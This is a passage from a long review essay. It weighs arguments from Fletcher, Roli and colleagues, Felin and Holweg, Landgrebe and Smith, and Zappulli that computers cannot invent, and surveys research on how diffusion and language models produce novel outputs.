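Fletcher also draws practical evidence from teaching soldiers, executives and children what he calls storythinking, the ability to think in causes and effects. He regards literature as a technology for improving this ability. He argues that if people become more inventive when they practise narrative, invention must involve more than logic and random association, which he says are all that a computer has.

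Fletcher and Benveniste (2022), in *A new method for training creativity*, describe three kinds of exercise. In world-building, people pick an unusual event and ask what new threats or opportunities it might bring. In action-generating, they imagine a familiar person in an unfamiliar setting, such as a former head of PepsiCo running the Department of Veterans Affairs, and ask what that person would do. In perspective-shifting, they use somebody else's reasoning to solve a problem. At one session, an executive proposed decentralising the work at a chain of 300 car-repair shops to speed up service, and a partner then had to apply that reasoning to a hedge fund.

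The article gives no trial results. It says much more research is needed to test whether the techniques work, and cites their early adoption by military and business instructors as a sign of their value. The two authors declare that they advise organisations on creativity training and could benefit from its success.

Fletcher later led a study of 32 pupils in the third, fourth and fifth grades, according to TLC's *The Best Way to Raise Resilient Kids, According to a New Study*. iGlobal News' *Creativity in kids can build resilience, study finds* reports that without training in perspective-shifting, fewer than half of the children could suggest a solution to problems typical of their age, and almost none could suggest one to a problem of their own. Of the children who had the training, 94% suggested solutions to both. A second study, at the same camp as the first, gave 28 children ten hours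 of broader training over five days and looked at their creativity, resilience and confidence in their own abilities.

The difference is large, but the groups were tiny. If half of the 32 children had the training, 94% would be 15 out of 16. The comparison was with children who had no such training, so any encouraging lesson might have had the same effect, with or without narrative. The solutions the children offered also may not have been original.

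The Army's studies used a better comparison. At the US Army Command and General Staff College, *Improving Creative Thinking through Narrative Practice* set out to compare the existing creative thinking class, a lecture and a practical exercise, with one that taught narrative perspective-taking. McConnell and Benveniste (2024), in *Narrative Creativity Training*, then described two experiments at the same college. The Army evidently liked the approach. It awarded Fletcher a Commendation Medal in 2023 for his work with Special Operations. In March 2024, according to Army University's *Approval Request for Program Evaluation of the Command and General Staff College*, a lieutenant general ordered more teaching hours on creativity after speaking with Fletcher and two others.

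Fletcher and Benveniste's book says that the US Army validated the training independently. This overstates the independence of the published research, because Benveniste co-wrote the study of the two experiments and Fletcher co-wrote another paper from the college's programme, McConnell, Petrie-Wyman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Creative Thinking Through Gameplay*.

Every participant in the studies was human, so even excellent results would provide little evidence about computers. The studies could show that asking "why?" and "what if?" helps people more than a lecture does, but not that a machine is unable to do the same exercises. For that claim, Fletcher has to return to his argument about logic gates. Anyone can ask a language model to build a world from an unusual event, or to apply one executive's reasoning to another's problem.

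Fletcher and Benveniste have described a way to score the results, adapted from a standard method in which a panel of experts rates creative work. The experts rate how surprising a plan is and then how confident they are that it will work, each from 0 to 10. A plan that scores near 0 for confidence is probably fantasy, and one near 10 is at best a minor improvement. A score near 5 means the experts can't tell whether the plan will work, which Fletcher and Benveniste take as a sign of a possible major innovation.

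An obvious weakness of the scale is that experts may also be unsure about a plan because it is vague. But because experts rate only the plan, the scale would work equally well on plans from people and machines if the experts did not know which was which. Such a blind comparison would test Fletcher's claim far more directly than another classroom study.

### Possibility, probability and scarce data

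Since his 2021 proof, Fletcher has put less weight on equations and more on how brains cope with missing information. He gives the fullest recent version of his argument in *Ohio State's Angus Fletcher*, an interview with Ohio State Alumni Magazine after his 2025 book *Primal Intelligence*. This version does not depend on the details of neurons and is considerably more persuasive than the proof.

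Fletcher argues that probabilities come from past data, so they cannot show how likely an untried action is to work. A person can still see the action as a possibility by imagining a chain of causes that would make it work, and can then test the idea by acting. Fletcher says this matters most where conditions change quickly and information is scarce. He says this is why Army Special Operations would never send AI on a mission by itself, although the Army would happily use it to search a database for patterns. He expects AI to remain incompetent in such conditions even if it acquires models of the world or runs on quantum computers, because "there's a hardware limit to logic gates."

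Any system that learns from records will have difficulty when a new enemy weapon makes those records misleading. More of the old records will not help, and a soldier may have only one chance to respond.

But a computer program can try an action that it has no record of. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, for example, found uses for ramps by trial and error. A program can also choose an unlikely action. AlphaGo played its famous move 37 even though it estimated that a human would almost never play it.

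Fletcher and Benveniste's account of how neurons invent things resembles reinforcement learning. In their 2022 article, they wrote that early neurons "insentiently pulsed out action frequencies" and modified them in response to feedback. They called this a trial-and-error mechanism that "blindly generated original functions that were winnowed through use". Computers have run such procedures for decades. If narrative thinking has its biological root in blind trial and feedback, then being built from logic gates does not rule it out for a computer.

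The same article also defends the hardware limit by comparing narrative to sawing and hammering, which Fletcher and Benveniste think are all mechanical processes but not computations. A simulated saw cuts no wood, but plans, hypotheses and novels consist of information, so a simulated planner can produce a real plan that an officer could read and carry out. Fletcher also insists that the brain is a machine with nothing magical about it, so he would need to identify something a neuron does that affects what people write or plan and that no program could reproduce. One-way firing doesn't qualify, because any program can imitate it.

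Fletcher's point about scarce data holds up better as a claim about efficiency. The hide-and-seek agents needed an enormous amount of practice to learn tricks that a child might work out in an afternoon. A machine that needs so much practice is of little use to a soldier who gets one attempt, even if it would eventually invent something brilliant. But researchers can measure how much practice a system needs, and the amount varies with the system's design and what it has already learned. Two programs on the same chip can need very different amounts, so the amount cannot be a fixed property of logic gates.

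## Other arguments that computers cannot originate, 2022 to 2026

Fletcher argues that computers cannot originate anything. Biologists, business scholars and philosophers have reached similar conclusions through arguments that do not rely on logic gates, so the faults in his argument do not apply to theirs.

### New uses for old objects

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that living things can find new affordances and computers cannot. An affordance, a term from the psychologist James Gibson, is a use that an object offers to an agent. For example, people use screwdrivers to tighten screws, but also to open cans of paint, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows.

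1. Nobody can list every use of an object in advance, because its uses depend on the goals, abilities and surroundings of whoever picks it up.
2. One use does not follow logically from another.
3. A program reasons deductively from a fixed stock of objects, properties and operations, which they call its ontology.
4. A program can therefore find a use only if its ontology already contains or implies it.
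5. General intelligence requires the ability to find new uses, so no computer can have it.

Roli and colleagues' best example is an engine block. Besides driving a car, it can serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold wine bottles in its cylinder bores, weigh down paper or crack coconuts on one of its corners. The fact that it makes a good paperweight does not imply that it will crack a coconut. A planning program could infer the coconut use from three facts: the block has hard, sharp corners, such corners break breakable things, and coconuts are breakable. They reply that whoever supplied those facts had already put the new use into the program.

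But someone who has known all three facts for years still makes a discovery when they first put them together. Likewise, a programmer might enter the facts for other purposes and learn about the coconuts from the program.

Roli and colleagues also compare a program's possibilities to LEGO bricks, which fit together in a huge number of ways but only by their studs. With sticky tape and a cutter, nobody could list all the possible constructions. This depends on the size of the pieces. A cut brick is something new if the pieces are whole bricks, but if they are specks of plastic a tenth of a millimetre across, it is another arrangement of specks, which a program that works with specks can represent.

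The same goes for ideas that people can put into words. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are 30^500, or more than 10^738, possible texts of 500 characters. A very simple program could print them one after another and would eventually print a description of cracking coconuts on an engine block, along with every other use that anyone could describe in 500 characters. The set of texts is fixed in advance, but it leaves out none of these ideas. The difficulty is searching it for the few good ones.

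A program that writes programs is even less limited to a fixed stock of concepts, because a general-purpose programming language lets it define concepts its author never thought of. EURISKO did a little of this when it added new kinds of field to its own rules. Roli and colleagues could still call such concepts predefined because they are built from the language's basic operations, but only in the sense that the alphabet predefines every novel.

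They come close to conceding the point when they compare their claim to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They accept that people can always extend a formal model to include a behaviour it missed, and conclude that no model will ever capture every possibility. That may well be true, but no inventor does either, and a program that can't find every use for an object might still find a new one.

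#### A robot, a coconut and an engine block

A program that controls a robot also gets information from outside its code. Roli and colleagues therefore imagine a robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block. By moving at random, it might bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp. But the robot has no way of knowing that these properties matter and the block's position does not. If opening the coconut takes several coordinated steps, and none gives any sign of progress, the robot can succeed only by luck.

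This is a real difficulty. Suppose the task takes five steps and the robot can choose among 100 actions at each. If it gets no signal until the nut opens, it may have to try all 100^5, or 10 billion, possible sequences. If it got a signal after each correct step, it would need at most 500 attempts.

A person with no idea what mattered would face the same 10 billion sequences. People do better because they have broken things before and know roughly what to try, and a robot can also learn from earlier tasks. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023), a review of robotics research, starts from nearly the same premise as Roli and colleagues but reaches the opposite conclusion. The same surroundings offer different actions to agents with different bodies and senses, so the review concludes that an agent, living or artificial, has to learn its affordances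 for itself.

Thompson's evolved chip relied on physical effects that nobody had described to the search program, which counts against the idea that a program can use only the properties somebody has entered.

#### Whose goals?

But Thompson chose the task, and Roli and colleagues think this matters most. An organism continually rebuilds and repairs itself, so things can be good or bad for it. A learning program maximises a score that a designer picked, so nothing matters to the program. Jaeger developed this contrast in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), arguing that living systems, unlike algorithms, make themselves and set their own goals.

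Roli and colleagues word part of this point loosely when they write that no action of an AI agent comes from "the historicity of internal organization". In *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter replies that this sounds like an obscure way of saying "memory", and that language models have gigabytes of it. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but it doesn't address the main contrast, since a hard disk also has memory and doesn't repair itself.

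Even so, an inventor can find a new way to reach a goal that someone else set, as when an engineer invents a lighter bridge because an employer asked for one. A machine with no goals of its own might be bad at deciding what is worth inventing. That would be a serious weakness, but it is different from being unable to invent.

Research on artificial life provides some evidence for the argument. In the simulation Avida, digital organisms reproduce, mutate and compete, and some have become predators or parasites. Roli and colleagues point out that the organisms could exploit a food source only if the programmers had made it edible, and that all such simulations eventually stop producing greater complexity. Lenat had noticed a similar limit in programs that test their ideas in a simulator. These limits are a good reason to expect invention to run out in a small artificial world, but they don't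 apply to a program that experiments in the physical world.

Roli and colleagues also consider the objection that their argument might have no practical importance, because nobody may be able to tell a sophisticated algorithm from a true agent by its behaviour. They reply that their account of organisms explains more. That reply defends their biology, but not their claim that computers will fail to produce certain inventions. At least one of their examples can be tested. They say the insights behind new mathematics are not algorithmic, so a program that found an original proof by itself would be evidence against this claim.

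### Flying machines and the opinion of 1900

In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that people could never fly in heavier-than-air machines. He said that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and that the heaviest, such as turkeys and bustards, had trouble getting off the ground. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist, declined to join the Aeronautical Society because he had not "the slightest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation. In 1903, after Samuel Langley's flying machine failed in front of a large audience, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take between one million and ten million years, but the Wright brothers flew about nine weeks later.

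Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, use this history to argue that AI cannot produce new knowledge. They use the term "data-belief asymmetry" for a belief that goes beyond or contradicts the available evidence. People who hold such a belief can work out what would have to be true for it to be correct, then run experiments that create the missing evidence. An AI system predicts from existing data, so in their view it can only repeat what those data support.

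Wilbur Wright joked in a letter that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". LeConte had looked at how much birds weigh, while Wilbur and his brother Orville watched how birds position their wings when they turn. They decided they had to solve the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. To study lift, they built a wind tunnel and tested wings of many shapes at many angles. According to Felin and Holweg, the brothers' measurements showed that the German aviator Otto Lilienthal, who had died in a flying accident in 1896, had overestimated lift in some of his data.

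#### What a model trained in 1900 would say

Felin and Holweg imagine a language model trained in 1633 on everything written up to then. They think it would have called Galileo deluded for saying that the Earth goes round the Sun, because most of the texts said the opposite. The same reasoning applies to flight in 1900. (Researchers have since trained real models only on old texts.)

An invented example shows how far this goes. Suppose that the training data contain 1,000 passages about whether people will ever fly.

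| Kind of writing | Passages | Passages that expect human flight |
|---|---|---|
| General press and science | 900 | 45 |
| Letters and reports by flying experimenters | 100 | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 135 |

If the model's answers match these proportions, only 13.5% of its answers to the bare question will be that people can fly. But if the prompt reads like a letter from one glider pilot to another, the proportion rises to 90%. The same model can therefore produce arguments for either side, depending on how the prompt begins.

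Rosco Hunter replies similarly in *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* (2024). Hunter asked the model Claude 3 Sonnet whether an ordinary table is conscious, and the answer was no. When Hunter began by telling the model that it was a creative scientist who developed theories of unexpected phenomena, the answer was that the table might have some rudimentary awareness.

This shows that a model can write down an unpopular opinion, which is easy. Hunter supplied the push towards an unusual answer. Felin and Holweg measure the strength of a belief by a person's willingness to act on it, as the Wrights did when they spent years and risked their lives on theirs.

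But Langley and Lilienthal believed in flight too. Belief explains why the Wrights kept going, but not why they succeeded where others failed. Felin and Holweg's account of the wind tunnel explains their success better. No reader, human or machine, could have learned from the literature of 1900 which published lift figures were wrong, because finding the errors required measuring lift.

Hunter agrees that a model cannot discover anything new about its surroundings if it cannot act on them, but adds that an experiment is a sequence of actions, which a model could learn to predict much as it learns to predict words. Programs such as Thompson's have run experiments for decades. But Thompson's program could not have decided that telling two tones apart was a problem worth solving, and Felin and Holweg consider formulating a problem a higher ability than solving one.

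#### How contrary the evidence was

Felin and Holweg say that no rational person who updated on the evidence should have believed in flight. This exaggerates how bad the evidence was. George Cayley had separated the problems of lift and propulsion in a 1799 design. Lilienthal had made many successful glides before his death. Langley had flown an unpiloted steam-powered model for about a kilometre in 1896. A careful reader in 1900 could have concluded that heavier-than-air flight already worked at a small scale, but that nobody had yet controlled a large machine with a person on board.

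*Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) presents a debate about the argument among scholars of business and computing. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School points out that the Wrights drew on 30 years of other people's research and failures, and says most innovation recombines earlier work. Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan replies that people also learn only from past experience. He thinks computers could reach new ideas by searching enormous numbers of combinations, having several AI agents challenge one another's assumptions, or joining language models to other kinds of model.

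Felin answers that accounts of recombination leave out the hard part, which is picking the few combinations worth trying when almost all are useless, and that people do this with a theory of what might work. This is a good objection to blind search, but not to a program like AlphaGo, which learned which moves were worth examining. Felin would probably reply that Go has a fixed list of moves, whereas a strategist may have to think of options that nobody has listed.

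Felin also cites a 2025 study of venture capitalists by Bonelli. Investors who adopted machine-learning tools put more money into companies that resembled earlier successes, and were less likely to back the unusual ventures that became rare major successes. This is evidence that a tool for predicting success from past cases can steer people away from novelty. It is weaker evidence about a system that proposes new ventures and tries them out.

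The introductory essay to the same journal issue, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, helps to locate the disagreement. It sorts strategic reasoning into four levels, each with its own question:

- What will happen if X continues?
- What happens if I do X?
- What would happen if we did Y instead?
- What model of the world would make Z possible?

Felin and Holweg mainly address the last of these, which the Wrights had to answer for flight. In their account, people frame new problems, and AI supports them by recombining concepts and testing assumptions. But they leave open, as a question for experiment, whether AI must reason about causes to do strategy well.

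Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, takes a middle position. She thinks that AI can speed up many steps in making a strategy, but that nobody knows what correct examples to train it on when the aim is a real innovation. This is a practical problem, and more precise than a general tendency to look backwards. It would be less of an obstacle where an experiment can supply the answer, as a wind tunnel does for wings.

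### A mind too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith gave a more mathematical argument in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets it out with page references. Landgrebe and Smith hold that engineering human-level intelligence requires emulating the human mind and brain in software, and that this needs a mathematical model that predicts their behaviour. But the brain is a complex system, and they say nobody can model such systems accurately enough. They conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible.

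They use "complex system" to mean, among other things, a system whose behaviour depends on more than its last step or two, and which a modeller cannot average over time without losing information. Conversation is their best example. What a person says next may depend on something that happened years ago and on what the other speaker intends at that moment. They argue that no body of past conversations could be an adequate sample for training a machine to take part in new ones.

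Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most a practical impossibility. They write that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model". To prove impossibility, they would have to show that no other type of model could exist, and they do not. Rapaport also notes that a textbook they rely on for their account of complex systems calls such systems "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that nobody will ever understand them.

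Rapaport then questions whether anyone needs the perfect model. Rapaport distinguishes simulating a system, which means producing the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, from emulating it, which means going through the same internal steps as well. Landgrebe and Smith demand emulation, but most AI researchers would settle for simulation, and even that need not be exact. Nobody expects human drivers to be perfect, for example, so a self-driving car could be useful without a mathematical proof that it will never crash.

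The demand for prediction is the weakest part of the argument. If errors in a weather model double at every step, an error of one part in a billion grows as large as the quantity itself after about 30 steps, because 2^30 is just over a billion. The model is then useless for predicting the weather, but it can still produce realistic weather. Similarly, a program could hold a sensible conversation without predicting what any particular person would have said.

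Language models can now hold a conversation on almost any subject, although nobody has a mathematical model that predicts how a conversation will go. Landgrebe and Smith, who consider mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, could deny that these models have it. But if mastery required predicting conversations exactly, people would not have it either.

The premise about emulation is even weaker for invention. Koza's programs produced patentable circuits by breeding random ones, without any model of an engineer's brain. Csaszar makes the same point with aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings. The brain may be too complex for anyone to copy a particular inventor, but a machine doesn't have to be such a copy to invent something.

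### Seeing with a living body

Zappulli finds a different account of creativity in the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese text that took shape late in the Warring States period (475–221 BCE). In one story, a man named Huizi receives a gourd that weighs more than 100 pounds. People usually made gourds into water containers or ladles, but Huizi finds this one too heavy to lift as a container and too big to use as a ladle, so he destroys it. His friend Zhuangzi asks why he didn't turn it into a vessel and float on the rivers and lakes.

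According to Zappulli, Huizi fails because he considers only the ways of thinking about gourds that his culture taught him, while Zhuangzi sees the gourd differently. The *Zhuangzi* describes reality as having a structure of its own but also as a "big clump" that people can carve up in more than one way. Zappulli compares this to an inkblot in which different people see different things. On this view, creativity involves perception as well as combining ideas, so Zappulli ties it to a living body that can try out different ways of grasping the world.

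Gibson's theory of perception gives this some support. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains that, for Gibson, people perceive things as opportunities that fit their own abilities, so that "to perceive the world is to co-perceive oneself". Whether a gourd is too heavy to lift depends on who is lifting it. A language model trained only on text has no experience handling objects, and written descriptions probably leave out much of what people learn that way. It may therefore miss or misjudge some physical uses of objects.

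But a robot also has a body, with a certain strength and reach. To exclude robots, the argument has to rely on the body being alive, and it is much less clear what life adds. One suggestion is that a living thing has needs, so it cares whether the gourd is useful. But Gibson thought that an object has its uses whether or not the perceiver needs them at the moment. A need might explain why Zhuangzi looked for another use for the gourd, but the gourd's ability to float doesn't depend on that need.

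People also base inventions on phenomena they cannot perceive. Nobody can see or feel a radio echo, so the inventors of radar knew about the effect only through instruments. If people can build on phenomena they know only from instrument readings, a machine that receives the same readings is not obviously at a disadvantage.

The gourd story can't show whether a model without a body could find a new use for an object, because the story is in print and may be in a language model's training data. A fair test would need unfamiliar objects and uses that nobody had written about. The models that scored higher than people at joining unrelated things, such as a whale and a mattress, provide some relevant evidence, because the task required interpreting one thing in terms of another. But nobody built the whale-grooming drone to test whether it worked.

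### How far each argument reaches

Only Felin and Holweg direct their argument at current methods. They extend it from language models to other systems that predict from past data, but say in a footnote that future AI might replicate the kind of reasoning they have in mind. Their argument hardly applies to a program such as AlphaZero, which played all the games it learned from.

Roli and colleagues' argument covers everything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could run. That includes robots and any future training method, though they allow that machines built from living cells might be an exception. A computer that found a new use for an object by any method, including trial and error, would therefore count against their argument. Landgrebe and Smith also draw a conclusion about all computers, but they base it on the limits of current mathematics, so their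 conclusion is broader than their evidence supports.

Zappulli's conclusion excludes any machine without a living body, whatever software it runs. It is also the hardest to test, because if such a machine came up with something as good as the floating gourd, Zappulli could accept that the idea was new and useful and still deny that the machine had seen anything.

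## How generative models make new outputs, 2021 to 2026

Many critics say today's generative models only interpolate, meaning they fill the gaps between their training examples without going beyond them. Budd and Scarfe relied on a version of this claim. Whether it is true depends on what counts as a gap when each example consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

### Inside or outside the training data

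One exact definition of interpolation and extrapolation uses the convex hull of the training data. Each example is represented as a point with one coordinate for each number in it, so a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 coordinates. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of these points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For pins on a flat board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new point counts as interpolation if it is inside the hull and extrapolation if it is outside.

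Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that models of complex data almost never interpolate by this definition. They cite a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball with d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of N earlier points unless N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d. For 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion points, and it nearly doubles with every two dimensions added.

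This is because a point lies outside the hull if it is further out than all the others in even one direction, and a high-dimensional space has many directions. Most of the volume is also near the surface, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had pointed out. In 100 dimensions, a ball with 95% of another's radius has only 0.95^100, or 0.6%, of its volume.

Balestriero and his co-authors found the same pattern in real photographs. They described each photograph using some of the 512 numbers computed by a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With 10 of those numbers, 90% of new photographs fell inside the hull of the training photographs. With 20, the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

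Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied by examining networks' last hidden layer, the final set of numbers a network computes before its answer. Most new examples did fall inside the hull in that layer, but accuracy depended more on how close an example was to the training data than on whether it fell inside the hull.

Neither result is much evidence about invention, because an output's position relative to the hull doesn't determine whether it is new. A copy of a training picture lies outside the hull if one pixel is brighter than it is in any training picture, so producing that copy counts as extrapolation. Averaging two training photographs counts as interpolation because the result lies inside the hull, even if nobody has ever seen that blend.

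### Pictures assembled from patches

Working out where a particular output came from is more useful, and researchers have come closest to this with diffusion models, which generate pictures. During training, developers add random noise to real pictures and the network learns to estimate the originals. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

A network that did this perfectly would be useless, as Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain. Let x be the noisy picture and y₁ to yₙ the training pictures. The ideal network pulls x towards the training pictures in proportion to

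Σ Wᵢ · (a·yᵢ − x),

where Wᵢ is the probability that x is a noisy version of yᵢ, and a is a scaling factor that depends on the amount of noise. As x gets closer to one training picture, that picture's probability rises and it pulls harder. The process ends with an exact copy. Any originality in a real diffusion model must therefore come from its failure to reach this ideal.

Kamb and Ganguli traced the failure to two features of convolutional networks, a common type of image network. The first is locality, which means the network calculates the change to each pixel using only a patch around it. The second is that it applies the same procedure everywhere, so away from the edges, a patch's position in the picture doesn't affect the result. They then derived the best possible noise remover with these two constraints.

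The resulting method compares each patch of the noisy picture with patches from anywhere in any training picture, and pulls it towards those it resembles. Distant parts of the new picture can be pulled towards patches from different training pictures. In the finished picture, each pixel has the colour at the centre of the training patch that its surroundings most resemble.

In the simplest example, the training set contains one black picture and one white one, and the patches are 3 by 3 pixels. The ideal network could produce only those two pictures. The restricted network can produce any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Vertical stripes satisfy this rule if each is at least two pixels wide. For a picture 32 pixels wide whose edges wrap around, the rule allows nearly five million different striped patterns.

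Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on real networks trained on small pictures of digits, clothes, faces and everyday objects. They gave the theory and the network the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures. The median r², a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and the pictures. They adjusted only the theory's patch size, which they measured in the real networks and which shrinks as the picture forms.

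The theory also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. By the final stages a patch is less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture may become a leg without any information about how many legs are elsewhere.

This is the best evidence that a generative model works by literal recombination. Fletcher's phrase about mix-and-matching pieces of preexisting structures describes the process almost exactly. But the pieces are small. Building a picture from patches a few pixels wide is more like building a novel from familiar words than from familiar plots, although the larger patches used early on also shape the overall layout.

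The theory also fits less well when a network includes attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. For one such network, the theory's median r² fell to 0.77, while the theory that the network only copies scored 0.48. The network often seemed to turn the mosaic that the patch theory predicted into a recognisable object. Kamb and Ganguli cannot fully explain how attention does this, and they note that more complex pictures require attention.

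*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the patch argument to diffusion models that work with discrete symbols. But most language models generate text one token at a time and use attention throughout, so nobody can yet trace a paragraph to its sources in this way.

### Measuring how much a model copies

Researchers usually check generated text for runs of words that also appear in the training data or in a large substitute collection. Lu and colleagues' Creativity Index compares text against web text, and its results depend heavily on whether close paraphrases count as matches.

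Such searches count a copied passage as original if the model copied it from a training text that is missing from the collection. Common phrases also match by chance, so investigators need to know how many matches to expect from a writer who copied nothing.

Researchers can avoid both problems by inventing the whole training set. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) trained models on pictures made of 36 black or white cells. The cells were divided into groups, and each group had to contain an even number of black cells. With groups of three, about 16.8 million pictures are valid. A model that had learned the rule perfectly and generated valid pictures at random would repeat one of the 4,096 training pictures only 0.02% of the time.

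Wang and colleagues' diffusion model learned the rule for groups of three after about 10,000 training steps. It began repeating training pictures noticeably more often than chance only after several hundred thousand steps. They call the time between the two the innovation window, because the outputs follow the rule without being copies. Doubling the number of training pictures delayed the copying by a factor of about 2.2. Harder rules took much longer to learn, and for the hardest there was no such window because copying began first. Models that write one symbol after another, like most language models, went through the same two stages. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) also found that diffusion models of images and of language learn to generalise before they memorise.

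Copying therefore depends on how long a model trains and on how much data, and is not inherent to the method. But Wang and colleagues also found that the new pictures mostly combined memorised groups in new ways, with little evidence of new groups.

This is weaker evidence that models only recombine than it sounds, because the experiment could hardly have shown anything else for the easier rules. Only four groups of three cells are valid, and all of them would appear many times in the training pictures. Only 2,048 groups of 12 are valid, and 4,096 training pictures would contain nearly all of them. Even a model that fully understood the rule would have had almost no new groups left to produce. There were plenty of new groups at larger sizes, but the models did not learn the rule there.

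In the benchmark where models joined unrelated things such as a whale and a mattress, Schapiro and colleagues found that models from the same company were 2.3 times as likely to reuse each other's invented properties as models from different companies. Shared training data or methods would explain this, but the overlap doesn't show that any model copied a property from a text.

### Leaps that need a plan

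Whoever made up the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers" probably thought of the punchline before finishing the question. A language model that writes from left to right has to produce "shoes" and "spies" before it gets to the word that connects them.

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that next-token training, which teaches a model to predict each token from those before it, is a poor way to learn such planning. They tested this on four artificial tasks, because it is hard to establish that the output of a model trained on most of the internet is original.

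One task is modeled on the joke. Each "parent" has several "children", and the model is trained on examples that list two children followed by their parent. It must then produce new combinations that follow the same pattern. The researchers measured the share of outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and not repeats of each other.

1. The sensible method is to choose a parent first and then two of its children.
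2. During next-token training, the model already has both children in front of it when it predicts the parent.
3. It learns the easy shortcut of naming the parent that the two children share.
4. This leaves it with no reason to learn to choose the parent in advance.
5. It therefore has to learn which second child can follow each first child.

The last step takes far more data. Suppose 100 parents have 50 children each. The sensible method requires about 100 × 50 = 5,000 facts about which child belongs to which parent, while learning which children can follow each other involves about 100 × 50 × 50 = 250,000 ordered pairs.

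Nagarajan and colleagues compared next-token training with training in which the model also had to predict all the tokens at once, without seeing the earlier ones. With the added task, a model with two billion parameters scored nearly five times as high on the two tasks about finding connections. The model scored lower with next-token training mainly because it repeated its training examples.

They also put a random string of characters before each training example. When they later gave the model new random strings, it produced varied and original outputs even though it always picked its most likely next token. They do not know why the strings help.

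The argument identifies a handicap of next-token training, which can still learn the pairs with enough data. In the joke task, listing the parent first would remove the difficulty, but three of the four tasks have no such order. On a realistic task, summarising news articles, the alternative training made the larger models' summaries only slightly more varied, and not in every test.

The experiments also did not cover models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model could choose "sneakers" in its reasoning and then write the question. Nagarajan and colleagues doubt that this is efficient when there are very many candidates, since the model might have to write them out one by one. Their concern about efficiency is reasonable, but people who write jokes also discard many drafts.

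Making models larger may help some kinds of creativity more than others. *CreativeBench* (2026), which scores both correctness and novelty, found that larger models improved more at combining ideas than at exploring. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, improved at combining but became slightly worse at exploring. The paper suggests that more training entrenches routine solutions, but the scores alone don't establish the cause.

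### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Most leading language models also go through reinforcement learning. For mathematics and programming, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Game-playing programs found new tactics in a similar way, by playing against themselves. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them more reliable at what they could already do.

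They usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 independent attempts (1 − 0.99^256 ≈ 0.92). A model can therefore have an ability that single-attempt tests almost never reveal.

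An invented example with two problems shows how training can raise one score and lower the other.

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts.

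Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The original model had solved 25 of these, with at least one sound line of reasoning for 24. It also assigned quite high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though they tested this on only two problems. By contrast, a model that its developers had trained on a stronger model's solutions did better than its original version at every number of attempts.

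Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, found that when models lost abilities during training, the losses were concentrated in problems the original model rarely solved. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and training gives it eight attempts, it has less than an 8% chance of producing a correct solution to reward. Meanwhile, training on other problems can make the model stop producing the rare solution.

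Yue and colleagues' result is important, but whether a solution was "already in the original model" depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. They acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even randomly chosen tokens would eventually produce the right answer. If unlimited attempts counted, AlphaZero would have learned nothing new either, because its untrained network could have played any legal game of chess by luck. The standard makes sense only for a realistic number of attempts, and a solution that would have taken a trillion attempts is new for every practical purpose.

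#### Results in the other direction

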